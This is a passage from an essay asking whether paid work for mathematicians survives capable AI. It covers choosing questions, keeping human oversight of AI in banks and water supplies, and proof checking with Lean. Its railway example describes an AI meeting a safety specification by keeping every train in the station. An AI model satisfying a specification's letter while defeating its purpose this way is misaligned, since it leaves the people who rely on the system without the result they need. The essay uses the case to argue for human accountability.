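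Litt then imagines a machine that also has this skill, writes beautiful explanations and asks many fundamental questions of its own. He still sees a need for mathematicians, because the machine's answers would not by themselves produce human understanding. People would also have to decide what to ask the machine, since only they can know what puzzles them. Choosing one's own questions is therefore safe from automation, but it is not necessarily paid work, since any library reader does it without pay.

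Choosing questions for other people can be a job. A government deciding which diseases to study, or a company deciding what to build, may want a person to make the choice and might pay a mathematician to help, but it would not need many. Universities now let thousands of mathematicians choose their own problems as part of their jobs because they also expect the mathematicians to solve those problems and publish the solutions.

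### Answering for decisions

Koberda also argues for keeping experts on the grounds of what he calls "epistemic self-governance". People need to understand important subjects well enough to judge what AI produces, or they will no longer know what is going on around them. Loh (2026), of Carnegie Mellon University, goes further in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, arguing that people must keep steering in every field because no species has ever handed control to a less capable one. A car can go faster than its driver can run, as long as the driver can still steer it. Modern AI is too hard to inspect to be left in charge of banks or drinking water without supervision, and Loh expects controlling it to create more skilled jobs than there are people to fill them.

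People may still be able to check the work of a system that is better than they are at everything, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. It takes a while to discover by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97, but only a few seconds to multiply the two numbers and confirm it. Lean can likewise check proofs that were hard to find. Avigad makes a related argument that mathematics is valuable because it lets people ask precise questions and demand answers in a form they can check independently.

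Lean can't check whether a specification describes what somebody actually needs. Suppose a railway asks AI to design a signalling system and prove that two trains will never be on the same stretch of track. A system that keeps every train in the station meets that specification. A person who understands both railways and logic would notice the problem before the railway signed the contract. Under the Solved Axiom, AI would probably notice it too, but a court cannot fine a program, and passengers would still want somebody to be responsible if the AI missed it.

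This is a strong human need, and it creates paid work when someone insists that it be met. Many countries require a licensed engineer to approve the design of a bridge and an independent auditor to sign a large company's accounts, and engineers and auditors earn part of their income because of those rules. Loh's argument shows that societies should want similar rules for AI, but not that they will adopt them or pay for enough people to make the checks more than a formality.

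Most of these jobs would also have little to do with pure mathematics, since no regulator requires a named person to be responsible for a theorem about prime numbers. A water company needs somebody who understands pumps, chemistry and how AI systems behave. A mathematician could learn those things, as many have learned finance.
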